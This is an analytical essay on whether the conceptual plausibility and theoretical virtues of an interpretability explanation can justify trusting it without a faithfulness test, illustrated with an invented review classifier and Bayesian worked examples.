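# Conceptual Plausibility and Measured Faithfulness as Grounds for Trusting Explanations of Neural Networks

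## Explanations of neural networks and two grounds for trusting them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers specify the steps, but a training procedure sets the numbers used in them, often billions, by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of example data. Nobody chooses the method the trained network uses to solve its task, and that method is usually unknown. Interpretability is the field of research that aims to discover it. An explanation in this field is a statement of how or why a network produces some behaviour, in terms of its inputs or internal parts.

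An explanation of this kind can be false, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to. One possible reason is that the explanation itself is simple, covers many cases with one account, makes exact predictions, and fits what people already know. Another is the result of a test that compared the explanation with the network and could have shown the explanation to be wrong. The question is whether the first kind of reason can ever be enough without the second.

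### What researchers look at inside a network

A network computes intermediate results as it processes an input, and the list of numbers at any one point is called an activation. Researchers have complete access to these numbers and can repeat any experiment exactly, but they lack a description that a person can follow. To provide one, they use the idea of features, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines as the basic units of what a network represents, which cannot be split into simpler ones. A feature seldom corresponds to a single artificial neuron, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit them before they can look for them. A circuit is a group of connected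 parts that together carry out a piece of the computation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) traces this idea to work by Olah and colleagues in 2020.

Researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to the inside of a network, to test whether a part does what an explanation claims. In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of France is" but replaces one of its activations with the one it computed for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the replaced part matters to the difference between the two prompts. The experiment cannot show whether the part matters to what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

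### An invented classifier

In an invented example, a shop trains a small network to label customer reviews as positive or negative. Unhappy customers in the training data wrote long reviews, and training produced a network in which one activation grows with the number of words. The network labels any review of more than 100 words negative. An analyst wrongly explains that the network detects the word "terrible" and labels every review that contains it negative.

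The analyst tests the explanation on 1,000 reviews, half long and half short. The word "terrible" appears in 480 of the 500 long reviews and is absent from 480 of the 500 short ones, so the explanation correctly predicts the network's label for 960 of the 1,000 reviews. The analyst also looks inside the network and finds an activation that is usually high when "terrible" occurs and low when it does not. This is the length activation, which matches the word's occurrence because most of the long reviews happen to contain it and most of the short ones do not.

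Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting an account by Harding, set three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it doesn't. The analyst checked only the first condition. A well-chosen intervention would have exposed the error. Putting the activation from the two-word review "Terrible service" into a short review full of praise leaves the label positive, while putting in the activation from a long review full of praise flips the label to negative.

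### Four properties that can come apart

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its readers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue for evaluating the two separately.

Conceptual plausibility is how well an explanation satisfies theoretical virtues and fits background knowledge, before anyone compares it with the model. This is narrower than persuasiveness. A theoretical virtue is a property, such as simplicity or consistency, that a person can judge without data from the model. An empirical virtue, such as accuracy, depends on how well the explanation fits that data.

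An explanation is behaviourally faithful if the outputs it predicts match the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if the steps it describes match the steps the model carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness more exactly as a close match, over some range of inputs, between the intermediate values *s*ᵢ that the explanation gives for each layer *i* and the model's actual activations *x*ᵢ. Because the match need only be close, explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree, and it may vary with the range of inputs.

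Five invented explanations of the shop's classifier show how far the properties can separate.

| Explanation | Convinces readers? | Conceptually strong? | Agreement with the labels | Agreement with the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network detects the word "terrible". | Yes | Yes | 96% | None |
| It responds to the writer's anger; where it labels an angry review positive, it has responded to irony. | Yes | No | No definite prediction | None |
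| It labels negative every review that ends in a full stop. | No | Yes | About 50% | None |
| It looks up each review in a stored list of these 1,000 reviews and their labels. | No | No | 100% | None |
| A complete listing of its arithmetic, with the final cut-off miscopied as 150 words. | No | No | 60% | All but the last |

The explanation by anger is convincing because it resembles the way a person would judge a review. But with its clause about irony, it fits any label and so rules nothing out, which makes it a poor explanation by the usual standards of theory choice. The full-stop rule would seem absurd to a shop manager, but it is short and exact and covers every review. It also fits what researchers know about networks, which often exploit accidental regularities in their data. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen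 holding them.

Real explanations can be like this too. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The explanation is compact and mathematically unified, but few readers would have found it convincing beforehand.

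An explanation can have explanatory faithfulness without behavioural faithfulness only if it is incomplete or approximate. If every step matches, the output matches too, because the output is the last step. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that anyone who can reconstruct each component can recover the behaviour of the whole. The miscopied listing is perfect except for one wrong number at the end, but if 400 of the long reviews have between 101 and 150 words, that error produces 400 wrong predictions.

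Faithfulness of either kind is a fact about the explanation and the model, whether or not anyone knows it. Measured faithfulness is the result of a test that compares the explanation with the model and that the explanation could have failed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) likewise holds that any check must be able to refute the explanation. Even such a test may not measure what it is meant to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task or model. The analyst's 96 per cent measures behavioural faithfulness, but it is weak evidence about the network's steps, because a network that counts words and a network that detects "terrible" would give nearly the same labels on those 1,000 reviews.

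### Four things "trust" may mean

Someone who trusts the explanation by "terrible" may think only that it is worth an afternoon of testing. Philosophers of science call this attitude pursuit and distinguish it from acceptance. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who began to investigate around 1980 whether bacteria cause peptic ulcers. Most of the evidence then favoured excess acid as the cause, but Fleisher argues that it was still rational for them to pursue the idea. A reason to pursue a theory need not be evidence for it. For example, testability is a good reason to work on a theory, even though most testable theories are false, because the test advances inquiry whatever the result. Fischer (2026) discusses the proposal that simplicity, scope and potential explanatory power are signs that a theory is worth pursuing.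 Sharkey and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat every first description of a network's parts as a hypothesis to be pursued, not yet accepted, and they complain that the field has commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions.

Trust may also mean preferring one explanation to a rival. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask which of two competing theories we should prefer. Such a preference is a weak commitment, since the analyst can rank "terrible" above the full-stop rule and still suspect that both are false.

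Believing an explanation means thinking that it is true of the network, or nearly true, and not just that it is better than the alternatives people have thought of.

Acting on an explanation also requires more confidence when a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose a hospital uses the shop's classifier to find complaints from patients, trusting an explanation that it responds to strong negative words. "Terrible pain since the new tablets" is a short message, so the network labels it positive and nobody reads it. The hospital needs more confidence in the explanation than a shop sorting its reviews does. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, applied this reasoning to science generally. He argued that no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how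 bad a mistake would be. In interpretability, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) similarly allows that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs, while faithfulness matters less for others.

Rudner's argument does not separate belief from action, and not everyone accepts this. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) reject the argument in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* and list, among earlier replies to it, Isaac Levi's distinction between accepting a hypothesis as true and acting on it. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi argues against the view that accepting a hypothesis is nothing more than acting on it in pursuit of some objective. The distinction is worth keeping for neural networks because either can occur without the other. If an explanation attributes a hidden fault to a model, an engineer who gives it a one-in-ten chance of being true may rightly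 delay the model's release without believing the explanation. Another engineer may believe an explanation and still refuse to risk a patient's safety on it.

### The model and the world

An explanation drawn from a network can seem to be about either the network or the part of the world that its training data describe. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate the two. Let *f* be the phenomenon, *h*\* the model that approximates it, and *g*\* = *E*(*h*\*) the explanation that a method *E* extracts from the model. Reliability is how well the predictions of *h*\* match the outcomes of *f*, and faithfulness is how well *g*\* matches *h*\*. Neither shows whether the model reaches its outputs in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. Oh and Jin therefore argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation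 of a perfectly reliable model would not establish how the phenomenon works. That would require other evidence, such as experiments on the phenomenon itself.

An explanation of a neural network is about how the network behaves. "The network labels long reviews negative" is a true explanation of the shop's classifier, even though it doesn't explain what makes customers unhappy. It remains true when the label is wrong. If a delighted customer writes 300 words and the network labels the review negative, the review's length correctly explains the mistake. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) likewise says that language models' incorrect predictions can come with faithful explanations.

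Confusing the two objects can also make an explanation seem more conceptually plausible than it is. The analyst's explanation fits background knowledge very well, but that knowledge is about customers, who do write "terrible" when they are displeased. It supports a claim about the network only if the network arrives at its labels in anything like the way a human reader would.

### The strong thesis and its weaker relatives

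The strong thesis is that theoretical virtues alone, without measured faithfulness, can justify believing an explanation of a neural network. A defender may grant that every explanation starts from some observed behaviour, but holds that no further comparison with the model is necessary. The thesis is true if virtues suffice in some cases, even if not in most.

The thesis has precedents in the philosophy of science, in work on inference to the best explanation. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is most probably correct, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if correct. He argued that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, describes a version still closer to the strong thesis, in which people should be most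 confident in the hypothesis that best exemplifies the theoretical virtues, including prior plausibility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives three rules for what such an inference permits. The boldest allows a person to infer that the best available explanation is true. A more careful rule also requires the explanation to be good enough in its own right. If theoretical virtues alone determine which explanation is best and whether it is good enough, either of these two rules yields the strong thesis. The third rule allows only the conclusion that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals, which supports preferring that explanation but leaves open whether to believe it.

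Other views related to the thesis make weaker claims about explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold in *Evaluating Explanations* that these virtues, theoretical and empirical together, are truth-conducive, meaning that they make an explanation more likely to be true, other things equal. One can accept this of simplicity and still deny that simplicity ever makes an explanation probable enough to believe. Gauderis and colleagues use conciseness only to choose among explanations that are already faithful to within a chosen tolerance. On the weakest view, a simple, unified explanation that fits what people know is merely a good one to test next.

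## The case for theoretical virtues as evidence of truth

Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Rather than reject the theory, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently suggested that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit, and astronomers soon discovered Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the episode to illustrate inference to the best explanation. Adams and Leverrier had a reason to believe in the planet before anyone had seen it, because it accounted for the orbit and left a very successful theory intact. If such reasoning is sound, a researcher could also have a reason to believe an explanation of a neural network before testing it.

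### From explanatory merit to probability

Lipton lists scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity as plausible explanatory virtues, and observes that scientists also treat them as support for a hypothesis. The match is imperfect, because the claim that opium puts people to sleep through its "dormitive power" is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing. Still, a good general match between how much a hypothesis would explain and how probable scientists judge it to be is unlikely to be a coincidence, and Lipton counts it in favour of his view that loveliness guides their judgements.

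This account describes how scientists reason, but Lipton does not claim to show that they are right to reason that way. "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" he asks. He replies only that David Hume's sceptical argument makes the success of every other inductive method equally mysterious. This means the sceptic has no more reason to doubt inference from virtues than any other kind of induction, but it gives no positive reason to think that the virtues are reliable.

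Theoretical virtues seem to be the only grounds for choosing between special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, a hypothetical medium for light. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Philosophers have nevertheless argued that people are justified in believing relativity, mostly on the ground that it does without the ether. But physicists had tested the shared predictions, so simplicity favoured one of two theories that had both passed. That is less than the strong thesis needs, although two explanations of a network that predict all the same outputs might seem to be in the same position.

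### Arguments that virtues indicate truth

The philosopher Swinburne holds that, other things being equal, the simplest available explanation is more likely to be true than any other. He calls this an ultimate a priori principle, meaning it does not depend on simple theories having done well in the past. In the version that *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes, other things are equal only if the competing theories have equal scope, make the observed data equally probable and fit equally well with background knowledge. Swinburne also thinks that fit with background knowledge reduces to simplicity and yielding the data, but Göhner, Kaiser and Suhm (2008) reject this reduction in *Is Simplicity an Adequate Criterion of Theory Choice?*. If they are right, a simple explanation that clashes with what researchers know about networks gets no automatic advantage from his principle.

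The Stanford Encyclopedia rules out a priori defences of inference to the best explanation, since hardly anyone now believes that explanatory force is necessarily connected to truth. Swinburne's principle concerns probability, so it may escape this objection, but anyone who doesn't find it obvious has been given little reason to accept it. The alternative is to appeal to experience. Richard Boyd argued in the 1980s that scientific methods depend heavily on accepted theories, and that the best explanation of the methods' success is that those theories are approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at the theories by inference to the best explanation, he concluded that such inference is reliable. Critics objected that Boyd's argument is itself an inference to the best explanation. A simpler defence is to count the cases where such inference has succeeded, such as the discovery of Neptune.

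Psychological experiments give mixed support for explanatory reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, Igor Douven found that participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to be more accurate, while Tania Lombrozo found that people sometimes grossly overrate the probability of simpler explanations. Any defence based on experience is also limited to subjects like those it draws on. For example, the discovery of Neptune is evidence that explanatory reasoning works in astronomy, but it bears on neural networks only to the extent that the two subjects are alike in the relevant way.

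Schindler offers a more elaborate defence in *Theoretical Virtues in Science* (2018). The virtues he discusses are empirical accuracy, consistency, unifying power, simplicity and fertility (roughly, a theory's capacity for further success). According to Nyrup's review, Schindler holds that these virtues give scientists good reasons to accept a theory, not merely to pursue it.

Schindler's central argument, as Frost-Arnold (2018) explains in another review of *Theoretical Virtues in Science*, treats scientists as witnesses whose independent agreement can make even a very improbable theory probable. Suppose that a theory starts with a probability of one in 1,000 and that each scientist is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. If ten scientists accept it independently, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them roughly even. Ten more raise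 the odds to about 1,050 to 1. Schindler argues that scientists who consider a theory with all five virtues come close enough to meeting the conditions of this calculation.

Frost-Arnold doubts that the judgements are independent, because a scientist is probably readier to accept a theory that 99 per cent of colleagues accept than one that 1 per cent accept. A further difficulty is that the near-unanimity Schindler needs would also occur for a false theory with all five virtues. He expects scientists to agree because a theory with all five will satisfy people who weigh the virtues differently, and this holds whether or not the theory is true. Once one competent scientist has established that a theory has the virtues, the agreement of the others therefore adds little evidence for its truth. The strength of the evidence depends on how often false theories have all five virtues, and the number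 of scientists who agree does not show this.

Schindler's historical cases are more persuasive. Mendeleev's periodic law gave uranium an atomic weight of 240 when the accepted experimental value was 120, and Mendeleev kept the law and rejected the measurement. Schindler takes this to show that other virtues can rationally outweigh empirical accuracy. Frost-Arnold disagrees because Mendeleev believed the law was accurate and the measurement was wrong. But Frost-Arnold suggests a better argument from the same facts. It seems that only evidence can justify doubting other evidence, and the law's unifying power justified doubting a measurement, so unifying power is evidence.

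Antirealists about science doubt that a theory's success shows it to be true of what nobody can observe. They hold that scientists prefer simple theories because they are easier to use. *Theoretical Virtues, Truth and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing* observes that whether philosophers count such virtues as strictly epistemic depends largely on whether they are realists or antirealists. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) applies the antirealist position to machine learning. In its framework, when two theories of a model fit the data equally well, simplicity can be a good reason to prefer one, but because it is useful, not because it indicates truth. Mendeleev's case is hard for this view to explain, because a law's convenience is no reason to think that a measurement is wrong. But the periodic law had its unifying power because it already fitted many other elements, so the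 case supports trusting a virtuous theory over a single contrary result when a large body of data backs the theory.

### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these ideas to neural networks. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework draws on four sources for its criteria for choosing between competing explanations.

The Bayesian part comes from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, who derive familiar explanatory values from Bayes' rule. According to the rule, the probability of an explanation *E* after some data *x* is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that it gave to the data. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

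log P(*E* ∣ *x*) = log P(*E*) + log P(*x* ∣ *E*) + constant

The term log P(*x* ∣ *E*) has two parts. Descriptiveness is how well the explanation predicts each fact separately, and co-explanation is how much better it predicts them together. Each has a theoretical counterpart, the value a person would expect it to have if the explanation were true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call these counterparts power and unification, and they call their sum precision.

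Ayonrinde and Jaburi take accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn. They take falsifiability from Karl Popper, and the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary from David Deutsch. Deutsch's example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes when Demeter grieves for her absent daughter, but a story about a different god with a different trouble would explain winter equally well. In the explanation by the tilt of the Earth's axis, every detail matters to the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count an appeal to general principles about neural networks as a virtue, following Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's account of explanation as deduction from general laws.

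The table gives their main definitions, where *x*ₜ stands for the data available when someone formed the explanation and *x*ᵢ for later data.

| Virtue | Definition | Meaning | Their classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P(*x*ₜ ∣ *E*) | Probability that *E* gives to the original data | Empirical |
| Fruitfulness | P(*x*ᵢ ∣ *E*) | Probability that *E* gives to later data | Empirical |
| Precision | Expected value of log P(*x*ₜ ∣ *E*) | How definite the predictions of *E* are | Theoretical |
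| Unification | Expected value of log [P(*x*ₜ ∣ *E*) ÷ product of the probabilities of the separate facts] | How strongly *E* connects the facts | Theoretical |
| Conciseness | Description length of *E*, given background theory *B* | Number of bits needed to state *E* | Theoretical |
| Hard-to-varyness | *E* is at a local maximum of log P(*x*ₜ ∣ *E*) − *k*(*E*) | No small edit improves accuracy enough to justify its effect on complexity *k* | Theoretical |

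Conciseness is one of three measures of simplicity in the framework. The others are parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, and Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that can generate it.

A small calculation shows what the unification formula measures. Suppose the shop from the earlier example runs each review through its classifier twice, once as written and once with the spelling corrected. Under one explanation, the two labels are independent and each has an even chance of being negative, so the probability that both are negative is one quarter. Under another, each label still has an even chance of being negative, but the two always match, so the probability is one half. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the second explanation has one bit of unification and the first has none.

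Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to rate four methods by how well each takes account of the virtues. Clustering, one of the four, sorts inputs or activations into groups and predicts the model's behaviour from a typical member of each. Its explanations are falsifiable, and they are simpler when there are fewer groups, but they don't identify a causal mechanism.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers judge the results mainly on accuracy and simplicity. The results also have some co-explanation, because one dictionary has to serve every activation in a layer. The method does worse on hard-to-varyness, because some features help reconstruct the activations but hardly affect the model's output, and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi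 think measuring simplicity by description length, instead of by the number of active features, partly protects against this.

Circuit analysis does well on causal mechanism, falsifiability and accuracy under intervention. It does badly on unification and general laws, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs the most promising method. These proofs convert an explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance, and so reward accuracy and simplicity directly. However, in 2025 nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

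These ratings apply to methods, and a method that rewards all the right qualities can still produce a false explanation. An explanation can also be true but unilluminating, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi show with what they call the straightforward explanation, a complete record of the network's computation on an input. It is accurate, precise and consistent, but they deny that it is a good explanation, chiefly because it is so complex. So although they define explanatory virtues as reliable indicators of truth, they want more than truth from a good explanation.

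For the claim that the virtues do indicate truth, they mostly refer readers to Schindler, and the framework gives no independent support for it.

### A ten-bit advantage

Simplicity is the virtue that most directly raises an explanation's probability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo report general agreement that it should enter Bayesian reasoning as a term added to the logarithm of the prior. In the simplest version, the prior halves with every extra bit of length, so P(*E*) is proportional to 2^(−length). Before any test is run, a 30-bit explanation then has a prior 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times that of a 40-bit rival.

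A little data can reverse the shorter explanation's lead of 1,024 to 1. Suppose that each explanation predicts the classifier's labels with 99 per cent confidence, and that the longer one is correct. When they predict different labels for a review, the longer explanation gives the actual label a probability of 0.99 and the shorter one gives it 0.01. One such review cuts the shorter explanation's lead by a factor of 99, to about 10 to 1, and a second puts the longer one ahead by nearly 10 to 1. A thousand reviews on which they agree would leave the odds at 1,024 to 1. The head start therefore matters most when nobody has looked for reviews on which the explanations disagree.

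An explanation can also be more probable than any one rival without being very probable itself. If 1,024 explanations of 40 bits fit the known behaviour, together they are as probable as one explanation of 30 bits. There are about a trillion strings of 40 bits, so this is not far-fetched. To believe the short explanation because it is short, a researcher needs some reason to think that few of the longer ones fit.

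The number of bits also depends on the language used to state the explanation. A language with a single symbol for some idea in the longer explanation could eliminate the ten-bit difference. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's frame of reference, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

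### How much of the framework works without data

Before they rank any explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require each one to be valid. It must be about the model, refer to real entities inside it, describe a continuous causal chain and make testable predictions. The testability condition is compatible with the strong thesis, because an explanation can be testable without anyone having tested it. The condition about real entities is harder to satisfy by reasoning alone. An analyst who claims that the shop's network contains a detector for "terrible" has to examine the network to establish that the detector exists.

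Among valid explanations, they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues. Fruitfulness is an explanation's success with data that were not available when it was formed, so assessing it requires testing the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify hard-to-varyness as a theoretical virtue, but their formula for it subtracts complexity from the logarithm of accuracy, and accuracy depends on data. If complexity is length in bits, and each extra bit halves the explanation's prior probability, the formula is the logarithm of the explanation's probability after the data, apart from a constant. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit would make more probable. Suppose an analyst's explanation predicts each label with 99 per cent confidence, and the analyst adds an exception to correct one wrong prediction. The probability assigned to the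 correct label rises from 0.01 to 0.99, a gain of about 6.6 bits. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, it makes the explanation less probable. The analyst can't do this calculation without knowing which predictions were wrong.

Deutsch's idea can be partly applied without data. Anyone can see that the myth about winter would work equally well with a different goddess, which is a good reason to distrust it. Being hard to vary is weaker evidence that an explanation is true, because every part of a false explanation can also matter to its predictions.

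A different problem is whether precision makes an explanation more probable. A precise explanation rules out more possibilities, so it seems to have more ways of being false. Frost-Arnold suggests that this is why Schindler leaves testability out of his argument for realism, although it is on his initial list of virtues. In reply to a similar argument by Bas van Fraassen, the Stanford Encyclopedia says that one theory obviously has more ways of being false than another only when it adds claims to the other. It is unclear, for instance, in what sense relativity has more ways of being false than Lorentz's theory. This reply answers an objection to precise explanations but does not show that precision counts in their favour. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that power, the part of precision that concerns separate facts, may be either a virtue or a vice.

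The benefit of precision appears once there are data. For each correct prediction, an explanation that predicts every label with 99 per cent confidence scores almost one bit more than one that always gives even odds. For each mistake, it scores more than five bits less, so it comes out ahead only if it is right about more than 85 per cent of the reviews. The benefit of unification also appears once there are data. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that a unifying theory offers many more tests, because researchers can check relations between facts as well as the facts themselves. With 100 facts, there are 4,950 pairs to check.

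Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define precision inconsistently. Their formula averages over data drawn from the set of possible observations, but doesn't specify how likely each observation is. In their text, as in Wojtowicz and DeDeo's formula, the average is over the data that would occur if the explanation were true. Only the second definition clearly lets a person calculate precision from the explanation alone. If the average were instead weighted by how often the model actually produces each output, precision would be an empirical virtue.

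### Building the strong thesis

None of these authors defends the strong thesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address the subject most closely, but they hold that no complete list of sufficient criteria for justifying an explanation is possible. Swinburne compares theories that predict the data equally well, and Schindler's argument requires accuracy and fertility along with the other virtues. The weaker claim that virtues affect probability has much wider support. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which calls for statistical testing of interpretability claims, accepts simplicity and other virtues as legitimate priors or as limits on which explanations to consider, though it objects that they do not always single out one explanation.

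A defender of the strong thesis would have to combine several claims. Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth, and the Bayesian calculation shows that this evidence can be very strong. The more careful rule for inference to the best explanation permits belief in the best explanation when it is also good enough. The behaviour that needs explaining can then rule out most rival explanations.

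Suppose researchers find a 30-bit rule that reproduces all 500 labels a network has produced, about half of them negative. Listing the labels would take about 500 bits, so a prior that halves with each extra bit favors the rule over the list by 2⁴⁷⁰ to 1. The match is also unlikely to be luck. There are only about a billion rules of that length, and the chance that any of them would reproduce 500 coin tosses is at most 1 in 2⁴⁷⁰. It would be unreasonable to insist on another test before believing that the rule captures a real pattern in the labels.

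But an explanation of the network also has to describe how it produces the labels. If the rule is that reviews of more than 100 words are negative, the network might count words, or it might count letters and reach the same label in all 500 cases. "The network counts words" may be the shorter description, but its shortness justifies believing it only if training tends to produce the mechanism that is shorter to describe in the researchers' language. The general case for simplicity does not establish that networks learn this way.

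## The case for requiring a test against the model

A researcher can find out whether the shop's network counts words or letters by giving it a review on which the two explanations disagree. Suppose the cut-off is either 100 words or 500 letters. A review of 90 words averaging eight letters each has 720 letters, so a network that counts words will label it positive and one that counts letters will label it negative. Running the network once on this review eliminates at least one of the explanations, which comparing their lengths in bits could not do.

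Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, instead of testing it against the model. The case for requiring a test begins with the weaknesses of this practice.

### Why readers cannot measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. A person who could compare the explanation with the model's reasoning would already know that reasoning and would not need the explanation. People who rate explanations must therefore be comparing them with something else, usually their own way of doing the task. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to human-written reference answers, because these record what the model should have done, while a method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

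A system can produce plausible explanations without any connection to the model it is supposed to explain. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce what a person would have written, whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest this may be the worst case of all, because the judge believes the account and it has legal consequences.

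An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. In another of their examples, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because the highlights look more sensible when the model is right, but none of the highlights accurately describes the model's reasoning.

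Judging by plausibility also penalises true explanations of strange models. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model's real mechanism may not match people's prior knowledge, in which case a faithful explanation will score badly. If a network really does label long reviews negative, an explanation that says so would be rated below a false one that says the network detects the word "terrible". Researchers still often evaluate a method by showing a few reasonable-looking, possibly hand-picked examples, according to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review by Nauta and colleagues. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that most studies of language models' explanations of their own answers assess plausibility by human ratings or by similarity to human explanations, which partly accounts for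 the high scores.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument rules out using human judgement to measure faithfulness, but such judgement may still be evidence. A researcher who has not tested a network can reasonably think one explanation more likely than another, just as a doctor can reasonably think a sprain more likely than a fracture before seeing the X-ray. Some theoretical virtues also avoid the complaint that readers are consulting their own habits. For example, one can count the bits needed to state an explanation without asking how a person would sort reviews. A defender of the strong thesis can therefore accept everything Jacovi and Goldberg say about plausibility and still hold that conceptual plausibility is sometimes enough.

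### Explanations made to persuade

The value of a convincing explanation as evidence depends on how it became convincing. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), by Jin, Li and Hamarneh, deals with explainable AI (XAI) methods that designers select or train for plausibility. Plausibility was the most common of the twelve criteria in Nauta and colleagues' review, and more than a third of the 181 papers that quantitatively evaluated a new method relied on it.

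Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that an explanation method should be judged against the model's decision process, not the reasons a person would give, because its purpose is to reveal what the model does. They compare rewarding a method for matching human reasons to adjusting a telescope until it shows the expected planet. If nothing else keeps its explanations truthful, the method can learn to produce human-sounding explanations that have no bearing on the model's decisions. Users generally assume that explanations are truthful, so such explanations "may deceitfully persuade users to trust the AI model".

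Their evidence comes partly from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours from 25 scans. A model suggested a grade for each scan and highlighted the regions that influenced it, and the surgeons rated how well the highlighting matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 out of 10 when a surgeon's final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it did not. This is weak evidence that the highlighting persuaded the surgeons, because a surgeon who had already reached the model's answer would probably also find its highlighting sensible. But Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, describe one case from their research in which a doctor was satisfied with an explanation and said that the prediction could be trusted, although it was wrong.

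Jin, Li and Hamarneh call an explanation misleading if it is plausible but the prediction it explains is wrong. When they compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans, the methods with higher average plausibility also produced misleading explanations more often. This partly follows from the definition, since a method that makes all its explanations more plausible also makes its explanations of wrong predictions more plausible. The result is also weak evidence about faithfulness, because a true account of why the model made a mistake counts as misleading if it is convincing, and because the 16 methods differed in how truthful they were.

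The argument from incentives is stronger than these statistics. Jin and colleagues compare using plausibility as a criterion to rewarding auditors for giving as many positive reviews as possible. An investor learns very little from such an auditor's positive review, because the company would probably have received one whatever the state of its accounts.

### When a passed test is evidence

The same reasoning applies to any test. Passing it supports an explanation only if a false explanation would have been less likely to pass. Suppose that a researcher gives an explanation a probability of 0.3 before testing it, on the strength of its virtues and background knowledge. A true explanation would pass the test with probability 0.9, and a false one with probability 0.2. If the explanation passes, Bayes' rule gives

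P(true ∣ pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If it fails, its probability drops to 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.05. Passing a second, independent test with the same rates would raise 0.66 to about 0.90. Repeating the first test on similar inputs would add much less.

If false explanations pass as often as true ones, with probability 0.9 in both cases, the calculation is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.63), which is 0.3. This is the same probability the researcher started with, so they learn nothing from the explanation passing.

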